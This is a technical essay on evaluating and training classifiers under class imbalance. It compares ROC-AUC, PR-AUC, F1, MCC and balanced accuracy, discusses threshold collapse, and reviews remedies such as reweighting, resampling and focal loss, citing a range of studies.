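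ROC-AUC is an average over positives, so the claim that negatives dominate it is wrong as it stands. With 100 positives, each has a weight of one hundredth, however many negatives there are. Moving one positive from the bottom of the ranking to the top adds 0.01 whether the ratio of positives to negatives is 1:1 or 1:127.

A better version of the argument concerns improvements near the top of the ranking. Suppose that at 1:127, all 100 positives rank just below the top 1% of negatives, and a new model moves them up to just below the top 0.1%. The number of negatives above them falls from 127 to about 13. ROC-AUC rises from 0.990 to 0.999 and PR-AUC from 0.26 to 0.72. Both areas are higher for the new model, as McDermott and colleagues would point out. But a reader who sees only the ROC-AUCs could easily think the improvement is trivial, even though it removes nine out of ten false alarms.

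The class ratio also affects which ranking has the higher PR-AUC. In another ranking, C, only 20% of the positives outrank every negative, and the rest are spread evenly among the negatives. C has a ROC-AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.80 for A. On balanced data, A also has the higher PR-AUC, 0.71 to 0.67. But C has the higher PR-AUC at 1:17, by 0.27 to 0.13, and at 1:127, by 0.21 to 0.02. Each ranking places positives relative to negatives in the same way at all three ratios, and only the number of negatives changes.

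Whether that reversal helps depends on how the model will be used. Someone who can follow up only 20 cases should choose C at any of these ratios, because all 20 will be positive. A screening programme that has to find 90% of the positives should choose A at any of them, because it raises fewer than half as many false alarms at that recall. At 1:17 and 1:127, choosing by PR-AUC would therefore give the screening programme the wrong model, and choosing by ROC-AUC would give the wrong one to the person with 20 slots. This supports McDermott and colleagues' main point that rarity doesn't determine which metric is better. Rarity does make a wrong choice of metric more harmful, since the two areas move further apart as k grows.

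However, their advice to use ROC-AUC for screening has a weakness, because a screening metric should give extra weight to the lowest-scoring positives, but ROC-AUC weights all positives equally. A and B have the same ROC-AUC, although B needs about twice as many false alarms to reach 90% recall.

A more specific number is often better than either area. For people who care about the top of the ranking, Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial ROC-AUC, which measures the area only up to a chosen false positive rate, such as 0.1, and is rescaled so that a classifier with no skill still scores 0.5. By this measure, ranking A gets 0.54 and ranking B gets 0.80 at every class ratio. In Richardson and colleagues' simulations, the partial ROC-AUC separated two classifiers that the full ROC-AUC could not. Saito and Rehmsmeier had used this kind of case to argue for precision-recall curves. But a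 limit of 0.1 is high when positives are very rare. At 1:127, it still allows almost 13 false alarms for every positive in the data.

*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects the full areas under the ROC and PR curves for tasks that must limit the share of false alarms among detections. ROC-AUC does not measure that share, and PR-AUC rewards having few false alarms at each level of recall, whereas the task is to find as many positives as possible within a fixed limit. If at least half of detections must be correct, the ideal scorer can find about 23% of the positives at a class ratio of 1:17 and 1% at 1:127. Those percentages are probably more useful to a user than the PR-AUC values of 0.34 and 0.09.

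Both ROC-AUC and PR-AUC can miss collapse. In *Restoring balance*, Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024) point out that neither area depends on a linear classifier's bias, the constant that imbalance affects most. At 1:127, the ideal scorer therefore has the same ROC-AUC and PR-AUC at the default threshold, where it finds 0.5% of the positives, as at a threshold where it finds 77%. Loffredo and colleagues also say that PR-AUC can't fall below the prevalence, but that is the no-skill level, and Boyd and colleagues' minimum is lower.

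## What accuracy, F1 and MCC show for a collapsed classifier

Accuracy, F1 and MCC can change when a classifier stops predicting the positive class, unlike ROC-AUC and PR-AUC. Accuracy barely changes, while F1 for the same collapsed classifier can be anywhere from 0 to 0.996, depending on how the software averages it.

### Scoring the all-negative classifier

Suppose a classifier labels every case negative in the two running data sets, which have 100 positives and either 1,700 or 12,700 negatives:

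| Metric | 1:17 | 1:127 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.992 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 of the positive class | 0 | 0 |
| MCC | 0 by convention | 0 by convention |
| F1 of the negative class | 0.971 | 0.996 |
| Macro F1 | 0.486 | 0.498 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.917 | 0.988 |
| Micro F1 | 0.944 | 0.992 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of negatives labelled correctly, so it is 0.5 for any classifier that gives all cases the same label.

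Because precision is 0/0 here, its harmonic mean with recall is undefined. Written in counts, however, the formula for F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

which gives 0/100, or simply 0. scikit-learn's *f1_score* function uses the counts and warns only if all three are zero. In older versions, scikit-learn's *f1_score* treated F1 as undefined whenever precision was, set it to 0 and raised a warning. The reported value is the same, but the function no longer warns users that their classifier made no positive calls.

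For MCC, the formula itself breaks down:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{C_{+}\,C_{-}\,A_{+}\,A_{-}}}.$$

Here C₊ and C₋ are the numbers of cases called positive and negative, and A₊ and A₋ are the numbers of actual positives and negatives. With no positive calls, the numerator and denominator are both zero. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, justify setting the result to 0 by replacing the empty cells with a tiny number ε, which makes MCC approach 0 in proportion to √ε. scikit-learn returns 0 without a warning and offers no other setting, although a user requested one in scikit-learn's *Add zero_division for single class prediction in MCC* (2024). A reported MCC of 0 can therefore mean either that the classifier made no positive calls or that its calls were uncorrelated with the true labels,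 and counting the positive calls distinguishes the two cases.

### Averages that hide the failure

F1 depends on which class counts as positive. By default, scikit-learn reports it for the class coded as 1. If healthy patients are the majority and are coded as 1, a classifier that finds no sick patients gets an F1 of 0.971 or 0.996.

Macro F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores. For the all-negative classifier it is just under 0.5, which a reader might mistake for the score of a mediocre but working model. Weighted F1 weights each class by its number of cases, so the rare class hardly affects it. Micro F1 adds up the counts for both classes before applying the formula. Each mistake then counts as a false positive for one class and a false negative for the other, so micro F1 equals accuracy. If a paper reports an F1 of 0.92 at a class ratio of 1:17 without naming the class or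 the average, the score could come from a classifier that labels every case negative.

### The F1 of calling everything positive

The no-skill level for F1 is above 0. A classifier that calls every case positive has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence, so its F1 is 2/(k + 2), where k is the number of negatives per positive. That is 0.667 on balanced data, 0.105 at 1:17 and 0.016 at 1:127. Cao, Chicco and Hoffman (2020) point out in *The MCC-F1 curve* that this value depends only on the data.

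Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if a classifier has no information and so gives every case the same score, calling them all positive maximises expected F1, however rare the positives are. An F1 of 0.6 on balanced data is therefore no evidence of skill, while an F1 of 0.1 with one positive per 127 negatives is more than six times the all-positive baseline.

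This causes problems in tasks with many separate yes-or-no labels, where people average F1 over the labels. If the network can't predict some rare label, macro F1 is highest when it always assigns the label, and micro F1 is highest when it never does. Lipton and colleagues saw the macro F1 effect when they tagged biomedical abstracts using a vocabulary of 26,853 subject terms. After they set the thresholds to maximise macro F1, their system assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test documents.

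### Why MCC depends on the class ratio

To calculate MCC as a correlation, write the true and the predicted labels as two columns of zeros and ones. Let π be the prevalence, q the share of cases called positive, TPR the recall and FPR the false positive rate. The covariance of the two columns is the share of cases that are positive and called positive, minus the share expected if the labels were unrelated:

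$$\pi \cdot \text{TPR} - \pi q.$$

Since q = π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR, this equals π(1 − π)(TPR − FPR). Dividing by the standard deviations of the two columns, √(π(1 − π)) and √(q(1 − q)), gives

$$\text{MCC} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

The difference TPR − FPR does not depend on the class ratio, but the square root does. The square root equals 1 when the number of predicted positives equals the number of actual positives. When positives are rare, it is below 1 if the classifier predicts too many positives and above 1 if it predicts too few.

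The classifier from the first confusion matrix has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 10%, so its TPR − FPR is 0.5 at any class ratio. Its MCC falls from 0.52 at 1:1 to 0.34 at 1:17 and 0.14 at 1:127, because the growing number of false positives makes predicted positives much more common than actual positives. F1 falls further, from 0.71 to 0.36 and 0.08 at the same ratios.

The identity also shows why 0 is the right value for a fully collapsed classifier. As q falls towards zero, the square root grows, but recall can't exceed q/π, so TPR − FPR shrinks faster than the square root grows and the product goes to 0. In a real data set, though, MCC makes a visible jump at the last step before full collapse. One true positive with no false positives gives an MCC of about 0.10 in both running data sets, but an F1 of only 0.02.

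### The ideal scorer at two thresholds

The ideal scorer's F1 and MCC depend heavily on the threshold:

| Class ratio | F1 at 0.5 | MCC at 0.5 | F1 if all called positive | Best F1 | Threshold for best F1 | MCC at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| 1:17 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| 1:127 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

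At a class ratio of 1:127 and the default threshold, the ideal scorer has a lower F1 than a classifier that calls everything positive, even though the scorer's probabilities are correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.08 multiplies the scorer's F1 by about 16. It then finds 18 of the 100 positives and raises about 115 false alarms.

F1 falls proportionally more than MCC in this collapse. At a class ratio of 1:17, the default threshold gives about half of the best possible F1 but three quarters of the best possible MCC. At 1:127, it gives 6% of the best possible F1 and 35% of the best possible MCC. When positives and positive predictions are both rare, MCC is close to the geometric mean of precision and recall. F1 is their harmonic mean, which very low recall reduces more.

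### Half of the best F1

Each best threshold in the table is half of the corresponding best F1 score, and Lipton and colleagues prove that this holds in general. F1 is twice the number of true positives, divided by the sum of the cases called positive and the actual positives. Calling one more case positive adds 1 to the denominator and, if the case has probability s of being positive, adds 2s to the numerator on average. This raises F1 if 2s is larger than the current F1. Calling cases positive in descending order of s therefore raises F1 until s falls to half of F1.

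*An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same rule with calculus. It also shows that the threshold maximizing the product of precision and recall is half the precision at that threshold.

F1 can't exceed 1, so the threshold that maximizes it can't exceed 0.5. The default threshold of 0.5 is therefore best for F1 only if the classifier is perfect, and is too high for every other classifier with correct probabilities.

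Maximising F1 also implicitly weighs misses against false alarms. By Elkan's formula, a threshold of F1/2 treats a miss as 2/F1 − 1 times as bad as a false alarm. For the ideal scorer, this ratio is 4.3 at 1:17 and 11.6 at 1:127. It depends on how well the classifier works and how rare the positives are, not on how much harm a miss does. If two hospitals tune for F1 on the same kind of patients, the one with the worse classifier will have the lower threshold.

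The label the rule gives a case can even depend on the other cases in its batch. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, the rule labels a case with a probability of 0.1 as positive if that is the highest probability in the batch. If the batch instead contains many cases with a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3, so the rule labels the same case as negative.

The half-F1 rule works only when the network's probabilities are correct. If the scores are wrong but still rank the examples correctly, *Optimizing F-measure* (2012) proves that some threshold still reaches the best possible F1. Finding that threshold requires trying several on labelled data, which is risky when positives are few.

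Suppose the scores are pure noise and someone chooses the threshold with the highest F1 on the data set with 100 positives and 12,700 negatives. Calling every case positive gives an F1 of 0.0155. If the top-scored case is positive, calling only that case positive gives 2/101, or 0.020. One positive among the 28 top-scored cases is enough to beat 0.0155, which has about a 20% chance of happening. The chosen threshold may then be so high that the classifier calls almost every new case negative, a collapse caused by tuning for F1.

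Lipton and colleagues' condition for the top-case version of this problem amounts to having fewer than k positives. With 100 positives, the condition holds at a class ratio of 1:127 but not at 1:17. In their simulations, each with a million cases, the chosen thresholds made almost every prediction positive at first, then almost every prediction negative as positives became rarer.

### Decision collapse or ranking failure

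F1 and MCC at a single threshold can't show why a classifier finds no positives. The two classifiers with ten invented scores each, one with decision collapse and one with ranking failure, both have an F1 and an MCC of 0 at the default threshold. At the best threshold for each, the first has an F1 of 0.80 and an MCC of 0.76, while the second has an F1 of 0.44 and an MCC of 0.33. Even these lower values overstate the performance of the second classifier, whose ROC-AUC is exactly 0.5, because its threshold was chosen on the same ten cases.

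*Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (Suárez-Barro, Vidal Aguiar and Lama Penín, 2026) reports a similar pair of networks. The benchmark uses MCC as its main metric, and its networks were trained on older compounds and tested on newer ones. On ClinTox, a data set with very few toxic compounds, KPGT and KANO had almost the same MCC (−0.012 and −0.014), but KPGT ranked the compounds far better, with a ROC-AUC of 0.91 compared with 0.67 for KANO.

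A lower threshold would probably help KPGT, but not enough to make it the best choice. Another network, 3MTox, had a similar ROC-AUC (0.92) and an MCC of 0.34. Its PR-AUC was 0.47, compared with 0.07 for KPGT, which suggests that KPGT ranked many harmless compounds above the toxic ones.

Cao and colleagues propose plotting MCC against F1 for all thresholds. The curve starts near zero on both metrics, where almost nothing is positive, and ends at the F1 of calling everything positive, again with an MCC near zero. In between, a classifier that ranks at random stays close to an MCC of zero. The ideal scorer's curve at 1:17 rises to an MCC of 0.34, so the plot would show that its poor result at 0.5 comes from the threshold. (Cao and colleagues rescale MCC so that no skill is 0.5.)

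### Whether MCC is better than F1

Chicco and Jurman recommend MCC over accuracy and F1 for all binary classification. They point out that F1 ignores true negatives and changes if you swap which class is called positive, while MCC uses all four cells of the confusion matrix and stays the same. MCC also has the same no-skill value, 0, at every class ratio, so readers can tell whether a classifier beats chance without knowing the prevalence.

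The main example has 91 sick patients and 9 healthy ones. The classifier labels 90 of the sick patients and all 9 healthy ones as sick. Accuracy is 0.90 and F1 is 0.95, but MCC is −0.03.

In this example, the positive class is the majority. If the nine healthy patients are treated as the positives instead, F1 drops to 0 and reveals the problem, as MCC does. Chicco and Jurman present six invented examples, and F1 is misleadingly high in only two of them, this one and one with balanced classes. In both, F1 is slightly below the value for calling everything positive, so comparing it with that baseline would have exposed the problem. In the two examples with rare positives, F1 and MCC are both low. Their real data set, on colon cancer, has 40 patients with cancer and 22 without, so positives are again the majority.

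The argument for MCC over F1 is therefore strongest when it's unclear which class should be positive, or when people report F1 without its baseline. It gives little reason to prefer MCC when positives are rare and F1 is calculated on the positive class.

They also overstate what a high MCC guarantees when they say that it requires correct predictions for most positives and most negatives, whatever the class ratio. At 1:127, a classifier that finds only 49 of 100 positives, with no false alarms, has an MCC of 0.70.

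*On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* (2020) reports that MCC "deteriorates seriously" on imbalanced data and concludes that it is unsuitable there. This contradicts the common view, repeated in the documentation of scikit-learn's *matthews_corrcoef*, that MCC is a balanced measure, suitable even for classes of very different sizes.

The identity for MCC confirms part of this criticism, since the MCC of the classifier with fixed rates of 60% and 10% drops from 0.52 to 0.14 as positives get rarer. Anyone comparing MCCs from data sets with different class ratios could mistake this drop for a worse classifier. But the drop is a poor reason to switch to F1, which drops even more. The drop in MCC is also useful to someone who has to act on the positive calls, because precision falls from 86% to 4.5% over the same range.

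Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, consider the same dependence on the class ratio an advantage of MCC. They note that one pair of recall and false positive rate can correspond to a broad range of MCC values, and conclude that ROC-AUC, which is built from such pairs, is unreliable. Both sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a metric should reflect the class ratio.

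Balanced accuracy avoids the dependence but can be high even when precision is low. In an example from Cao and colleagues, a classifier finds all 10 positives among 100 cases but also labels 30 negatives as positive. Balanced accuracy is 0.83, although only a quarter of the positive predictions are correct. MCC is 0.41 and F1 is 0.40.

Lipton and colleagues note that precision and recall reported separately are more informative than F1 alone. If the prevalence is also reported, readers can calculate every metric in this dispute, as long as the classifier has correctly identified at least one positive. For a fully collapsed classifier, reporting the number of positive predictions is enough.

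## Training experiments that vary the class ratio

In 2018, Buda, Maki and Mazurowski published the first systematic experiment on class imbalance in deep image networks, *A systematic study of the class imbalance problem in convolutional neural networks*. They took three data sets with equally large classes and removed images from some classes to make them rare:

| Data set | Classes | Images per common class | Class ratios | Networks trained |
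|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 5,000 | 1:10 to 1:5,000 | 22,500 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | 5,000 | 1:2 to 1:50 | 640 |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1:10, 1:50 and 1:100 | 15 |

The ratios compare one rare class with one common class. The test sets stayed balanced. The main metric was the ROC-AUC for distinguishing each class from all the others, averaged over the classes.

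On ImageNet, ROC-AUC was 0.995 with balanced classes and 0.994 with 100 rare classes at a ratio of 1:10. It fell to 0.963 with 800 rare classes at 1:50 and to about 0.904 with 900 rare classes at 1:100. The harm depended heavily on task difficulty. A similar drop took about 100 times as much imbalance on MNIST as on CIFAR-10.

ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, so these drops suggest worse ranking, but with several classes they can occur even if the network's probabilities are correct for the training data. Suppose class A is 100 times as common as classes B and C. The network's score for B then depends mostly on how B compares with A and hardly on how it compares with C, but A and C count equally in a balanced test set. The best ranking for the training data is therefore not the best for the test set. This can't happen with only two classes, because changing the ratio shifts every logit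 by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

Buda and colleagues also ranked several remedies. Oversampling, which repeats images of the rare classes, gave the highest ROC-AUC in almost every test on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Undersampling, which discards images of the common classes, often scored lower than training without a remedy. Two-phase training, which trains on resampled data and then retrains the last layers on the original data, usually scored between training without a remedy and the resampling method it started from. On ImageNet at 1:100, training without a remedy had the highest average ROC-AUC (0.904), followed by oversampling (0.883) and undersampling (0.854). Buda and colleagues treat this last result with caution because repeated runs with undersampling differed by more than 0.04.

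### What else changes with the ratio

Removing positives makes the class ratio more extreme, but it also leaves fewer positives to learn from. Starting with 100 positives and 1,700 negatives, there are three simple ways to get from 1:17 to about 1:127:

| Method | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Remove positives | 13 | 1,700 |
| Keep the total at 1,800 | 14 | 1,786 |
| Add negatives | 100 | 12,700 |

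Adding only negatives changes the ratio without changing the number of positives. Buda and colleagues instead removed images from the rare classes, so at 1:100 each rare ImageNet class had only ten images left, and the training set had shrunk to about a tenth of its original size.

Oversampling recovered part of the lost ROC-AUC on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without adding new images. This is good evidence that the class ratio itself does some harm during training, in addition to the harm from losing data. Oversampling didn't match the results of training on the full balanced data, and the missing images probably explain much of the remaining gap.

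The other argument is based on two sets with the same total number of images. In the first, half the classes have the smallest size and half the largest. In the second, class sizes fall evenly from largest to smallest. The drop was much larger in the first set, which rules out the total number of images as the cause. But the first set also has many more classes at the smallest size, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the ratio from that of the number of images per rare class.

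Fang and colleagues' test did keep the rare images and enlarge the common classes, but it measured accuracy, not ranking.

### Recall during training

Mustapha, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Impact of Class Imbalance on the Learning Dynamics*, tracked both classes through training on 30 binary data sets of tabular measurements, with class ratios from 1:1.9 to 1:129. They trained networks with two to six hidden layers of 50 units on 80% of each data set, using Adam for at least 250 epochs.

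On every data set, the networks correctly labelled at least 99% of the training negatives within three epochs. Recall on the training positives mostly fell to zero in the same period and rose only later. By the end of training, the networks classified every training case correctly. On the test data, recall was generally well below the share of negatives labelled correctly, and the gap tended to be wider at more extreme class ratios. On three balanced data sets used for comparison, the networks learned both classes at about the same speed.

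The early fall in recall would be expected if training first lowers all scores towards the prevalence. Mustapha and colleagues attribute the poor test recall to overfitting, and the perfect training fit supports this. However, they report test results only as labels, without a ROC-AUC, so some of the missed positives may have ranked above most negatives but fallen below the threshold.

Li, Roughan and Karunarathne (2026), in *A time-series classification framework for individual-level absenteeism prediction under severe class imbalance*, measured the gradients themselves. Their network predicted absences from the previous 80 days of attendance, using simulated records for 1,000 employees. About 2.3% of the records were absences, a ratio of 1:42. (The paper calls attendance the positive class. Here, absences are the positives.)

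One of their networks used focal loss, a version of cross-entropy that gives less weight to cases the network already classifies well. Focal loss also weights each class. Its standard setting, intended for a rare class labelled 1, gave each attended day three times the weight of an absence, which made the effective ratio of absences to attended days 1:127. In the subset used for the gradient test, the ratio was 1:39.5 before weighting, so in simple theory attended days should supply about 119 times as much gradient as absences when every score is 0.5.

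The measured ratio stayed far below 119 throughout the first 20 epochs. The researchers attribute this to batch normalization, which rescales a network's features using their averages over each batch. They note that the scores moved away from 0.5 within the first few batches. By the end of the first epoch, the average predicted probability of attendance was about 0.87 for attended days and 0.78 for absences. Putting these averages into the focal loss formula lowers the predicted ratio from 119 to about 1, so the change in scores alone could explain most of the shortfall.

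The network still detected only 12.4% of the absences. After 20 epochs, its average predicted probability of absence was 0.38 for absences and about 0.1 for attended days. This looks like decision collapse, because absences tended to score higher but mostly stayed below 0.5. Gradients of similar size therefore don't guarantee good recall. Recall rose to 81% with class weights that cancelled the imbalance and no extra focus on hard cases.

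### Overlap and the number of positives

Some of the data sets in Mustapha and colleagues' experiment did not show the early fall to zero recall, despite extreme class ratios. The researchers measured class separation with the silhouette coefficient, which compares each case's distance to its own class with its distance to the other class. A value near 1 means compact, well-separated classes, and a value near 0 means overlap.

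| Data set | Class ratio | Positives | Silhouette coefficient | Recall fell to zero early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone19 | 1:129 | 32 | −0.02 | Yes |
| Protein homology | 1:111 | 1,296 | 0.56 | No |
| Network attacks | 1:100 | 22 | 0.91 | No |
| Mammography | 1:42 | 260 | 0.45 | No |
| Ecoli (0-1-3-7 vs 2-6) | 1:39 | 7 | 0.46 | Yes |

(The paper's text gives the network-attack data a ratio of 1:110, but its table of data sets gives 1:100.)

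The network-attack data had only 22 positives, but they were so distinct that the network learned both classes at the same rate and did well on the test data. The protein data were less well separated but had far more positives, and the network learned them more slowly than the negatives without first misclassifying them all. In Abalone19, the positives were both few and hard to separate from the negatives.

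Mammography and ecoli are the most useful data sets to compare because their class ratios and silhouette coefficients are almost the same. The clearest difference is that mammography has 260 positives and ecoli has 7. Only the network trained on ecoli misclassified all its positives early in training. This supports the view that the absolute number of positives matters, although the data sets come from different fields and differ in many other ways.

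The batch sizes may explain part of the difference. Mustapha and colleagues made each batch between 1/100 and 1/32 of the data set, so a batch contained on average 13 to 40 positives from the protein data but at most one from Abalone19. The larger protein data set therefore gave a steadier estimate of the positives' gradient, without adding steps per epoch.

The test results for the smallest data sets are very uncertain. A 20% test set contains about six positives from Abalone19, four from the network-attack data and one from ecoli. Missing one network attack would lower recall by 25 percentage points.

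Nawaz, Ahmad and Khan (2025), in *Benchmarking Binary Classifiers Under Class Imbalance Without Rebalancing Techniques*, kept all training negatives and cut the positives in steps from 100% to 1% of their original number. In separate tests, they kept only five, three or one of the positives. They used 19 real data sets and five artificial ones. They left the class ratio of the test data unchanged, so any drop in PR-AUC came from a worse ranking.

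On the artificial data, performance depended heavily on the shape of the classes. When a straight line separated the classes well, most classifiers kept a high ROC-AUC even with a single training positive. When the classes overlapped, every classifier got worse as the number of training positives fell. Nearly all of them also did badly on an XOR pattern, in which each class occupies two opposite corners of a square. A classifier trained on one positive can't learn that the opposite corner also contains positives, so the problem here is too few positive examples and would remain even with few negatives.

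On the real data, average ROC-AUC and PR-AUC fell as positives were removed. Nawaz and colleagues conclude that simple models such as decision trees become unreliable below 25% of the original positives. That percentage means little across data sets of different sizes. Their breast cancer data, for example, contain eight positives, with six or seven in each training set. After rounding, the 25%, 10%, 5% and 1% levels all leave one positive, so any difference between those levels must come from chance, such as which positive remained.

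The only neural network in the benchmark was TabPFN, which needs no further training. It kept the best scores at nearly every level of imbalance. This is encouraging for this kind of model, but it is weak evidence of how imbalance affects a network that has to learn its weights from the same few positive examples.

### Training at one ratio and testing at another

In *Medical Heuristic Learning*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the training ratio from 1:1 to 1:50 while keeping the test set balanced. One task was to predict depression from substances in the blood, and the other, which proved easier, was a prediction task for critical care patients. The researchers kept the total number of training cases fixed, so more extreme ratios also meant fewer positives. All the standard classifiers used a threshold of 0.5, with no correction for imbalance.

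The table shows how many of 1,500 test positives each classifier found after training on 3,000 cases, summed over three runs. The "formula" rows give the ideal-scorer formulas' predictions, with the distance between the two curves set to match logistic regression's accuracy at a 1:1 class ratio. That distance corresponds to a ROC-AUC of about 0.68 for depression and 0.84 for critical care.

| Task | Classifier | 1:1 | 1:2 | 1:5 | 1:10 | 1:50 |
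|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Plain neural network | 882 | 427 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| Depression | Transformer | 926 | 614 | 78 | 10 | 7 |
| Depression | Logistic regression | 917 | 356 | 56 | 11 | 1 |
| Depression | Formula | 939 | 337 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Critical care | Plain neural network | 872 | 740 | 685 | 344 | 12 |
| Critical care | Transformer | 1,079 | 891 | 722 | 596 | 149 |
| Critical care | Logistic regression | 1,050 | 814 | 566 | 373 | 80 |
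| Critical care | Formula | 1,143 | 885 | 508 | 275 | 32 |

At 1:10, the plain network found no positives on the depression task but still found 344 on the critical care task. The formulas predict the same pattern, even though they assume correct probabilities and no training problems. At the most extreme ratios, most of the trained classifiers found more positives than predicted. The collapse in this experiment is therefore mostly what a threshold of 0.5 would produce when the classes overlap. Without ROC-AUCs, we cannot tell how much the ranking also worsened.

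Tripling the training data did little to help logistic regression find positives. On the critical care task at 1:50, it found 76 after training on 1,000 cases and 80 after training on 3,000, even though the training positives rose from about 20 to 59. On the depression task, the count fell from 10 to 1. More positives can improve the ranking, but they don't remove the shift in scores caused by the class ratio. The transformer benefited on the critical care task, where its count rose from 71 to 149.

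Xu and colleagues also reversed the ratios. When trained on 50 positives for every negative, the plain network classified every test case as positive on both tasks. On the depression task, its F1 was 0.667, higher than the 0.607 it achieved after balanced training, when it could distinguish the classes to some extent.

The paper's own method, in which a language model writes and revises decision rules as code, performed better than the other classifiers in most of the extreme tests. On the critical care task at 1:50, it found 914 of the 1,500 positives, with 283 false alarms. However, it used a balanced validation set to choose among versions of its rules, while the other classifiers kept a fixed threshold. Tuning those thresholds on the same validation set would make the comparison fairer.

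In a genomic experiment, Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué removed positives from a balanced data set to reach ratios up to 1:100. They tested no neural networks, but four models with simple assumptions about the data, including logistic regression, behaved much like Xu and colleagues' classifiers. The four models' recall fell from about 75–80% at 1:1 to nearly zero at 1:20. If errors were equally common in both classes at 1:1, the ideal-scorer formulas would give 6% to 17% recall at 1:20, so the threshold explains most of the fall but perhaps not all of it.

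At a class ratio of 1:100 with 400 training cases, logistic regression found no positives, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, still found a few. Changing the ratio also reduced the number of positives, from 200 at 1:1 to about four at 1:100, although Bandolo Essomba and Fokoué say they changed only the ratio. With about four positives, the estimated weights would be unreliable even if the threshold were perfect.

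### When some runs fail and others succeed

A network can also predict only the most common class because a particular training run went wrong. *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse* (2022) describes this problem in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a specific task. The researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT-large with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the training examples. They counted a run as failed if its score was close to or below that of always predicting the most common class. Other runs succeeded on the same data, so the class ratio alone can't explain these failures.

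They left the failed runs out of their averages, which makes sense for comparing methods but hides how often training collapses. Buda and colleagues had a similar problem on CIFAR-10. Some networks got stuck with very poor results, and training on more imbalanced data worked only with a lower learning rate. They trained eight networks for each setting and kept the one with the best test score. Their CIFAR-10 results therefore show what a network can achieve at a given ratio when training goes well, and probably understate how much imbalance hurts performance when a network is trained only once.

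A more extreme class ratio may make majority-class collapse more likely. *Command-line Obfuscation Detection using Small Language Models* (2024) describes a language model fine-tuned to detect commands that attackers had disguised. The researchers settled on ten harmless commands for every disguised one because, beyond a ratio of 1:30, training became unstable and the model ended up predicting only the harmless class. They don't report ROC-AUC for the failed settings, and the 1:30 limit is probably specific to their model and data.

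The class ratio can affect how a language model classifies examples even when its weights don't change. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) used an automated search to find prompts that would make a model classify examples correctly. In all four comparisons, prompts found using an 80:20 mix of classes gave lower recall on the rare class than prompts found using balanced examples, although one difference was within the margin of uncertainty. The balanced prompts gave lower recall on the common class each time, much as lowering the threshold for predicting the rare class would.

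## Experiments with thresholds, reweighting and resampling

Trying remedies for majority-class collapse can help diagnose its cause. Lowering the threshold is enough to fix decision collapse, but fixing a ranking failure requires a change in training that raises ROC-AUC or PR-AUC. Many remedies change both the scores and the ranking, so it is useful to compare them with an ordinarily trained network at a lower threshold.

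### What each remedy does to the scores

Threshold moving leaves the trained network alone and changes only the cut-off, which people set from costs or tune on held-out data.

Class weights multiply the loss on each positive by a number w. Suppose a share q of a group of look-alike cases is positive and all of them get the score p. The average loss is then −wq ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is lowest when

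$$\frac{p}{1-p} = w \times \frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Weighting adds ln w to the correct logit. With w = k, this cancels the −ln k in the ideal scorer's logit. The ranking of examples stays the same. A threshold of 0.5 on the weighted scores gives the same classifications as a threshold equal to the prevalence on the unweighted scores, so the ideal scorer's recall rises to 77% and its false positive rate rises to 23%.

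However, the scores are no longer correct probabilities. At 1:127, a case with a 5% chance of being positive gets a score of 0.87. The ideal scorer's average score rises to 0.32, about 40 times the prevalence. Subtracting ln w from every logit undoes the distortion.

Oversampling each positive k times has the same average effect as giving it a weight of k. Keeping only one negative in k also adds ln k to the logit, but using this to balance the classes at 1:127 leaves only 200 of the 12,800 cases. For the ideal scorer's feature, this raises the standard error of the difference between the class averages from 0.10 to 0.14.

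SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, creates new positives. According to *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026), it picks a positive and one of its five nearest positive neighbours, then places a new case at a random point on the line between them. This changes the distribution of the positive class as well as its size, so the logit may not shift by ln k.

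Focal loss multiplies the cross-entropy of each case by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the score given to the correct class. With γ = 2, a common setting, a case with s = 0.9 keeps only 1% of its cross-entropy. The score that minimises focal loss is 0.26 for a group with 5.6% positives and 0.14 for a group with 0.78% positives. Low scores move closer to 0.5, but only groups with more than 50% positives score above it. Without class weights, focal loss therefore doesn't restore recall at the default threshold in a fully trained network.

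Setting the initial bias to the log odds of the minority class affects only the start of training. The log odds are −ln k when there are k majority examples for each minority example. A TensorFlow tutorial does this on card payments with one fraud for every 578 honest payments. The resulting bias of −6.36 makes the initial loss about 50 times smaller but doesn't raise any scores.

Reweighting and resampling may also improve learning. When positives are rare, the feature signal is weak, which slows training, and balancing the classes strengthens that signal. If training stops early, balancing could therefore help the network rank cases better.

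### Two tests on card fraud

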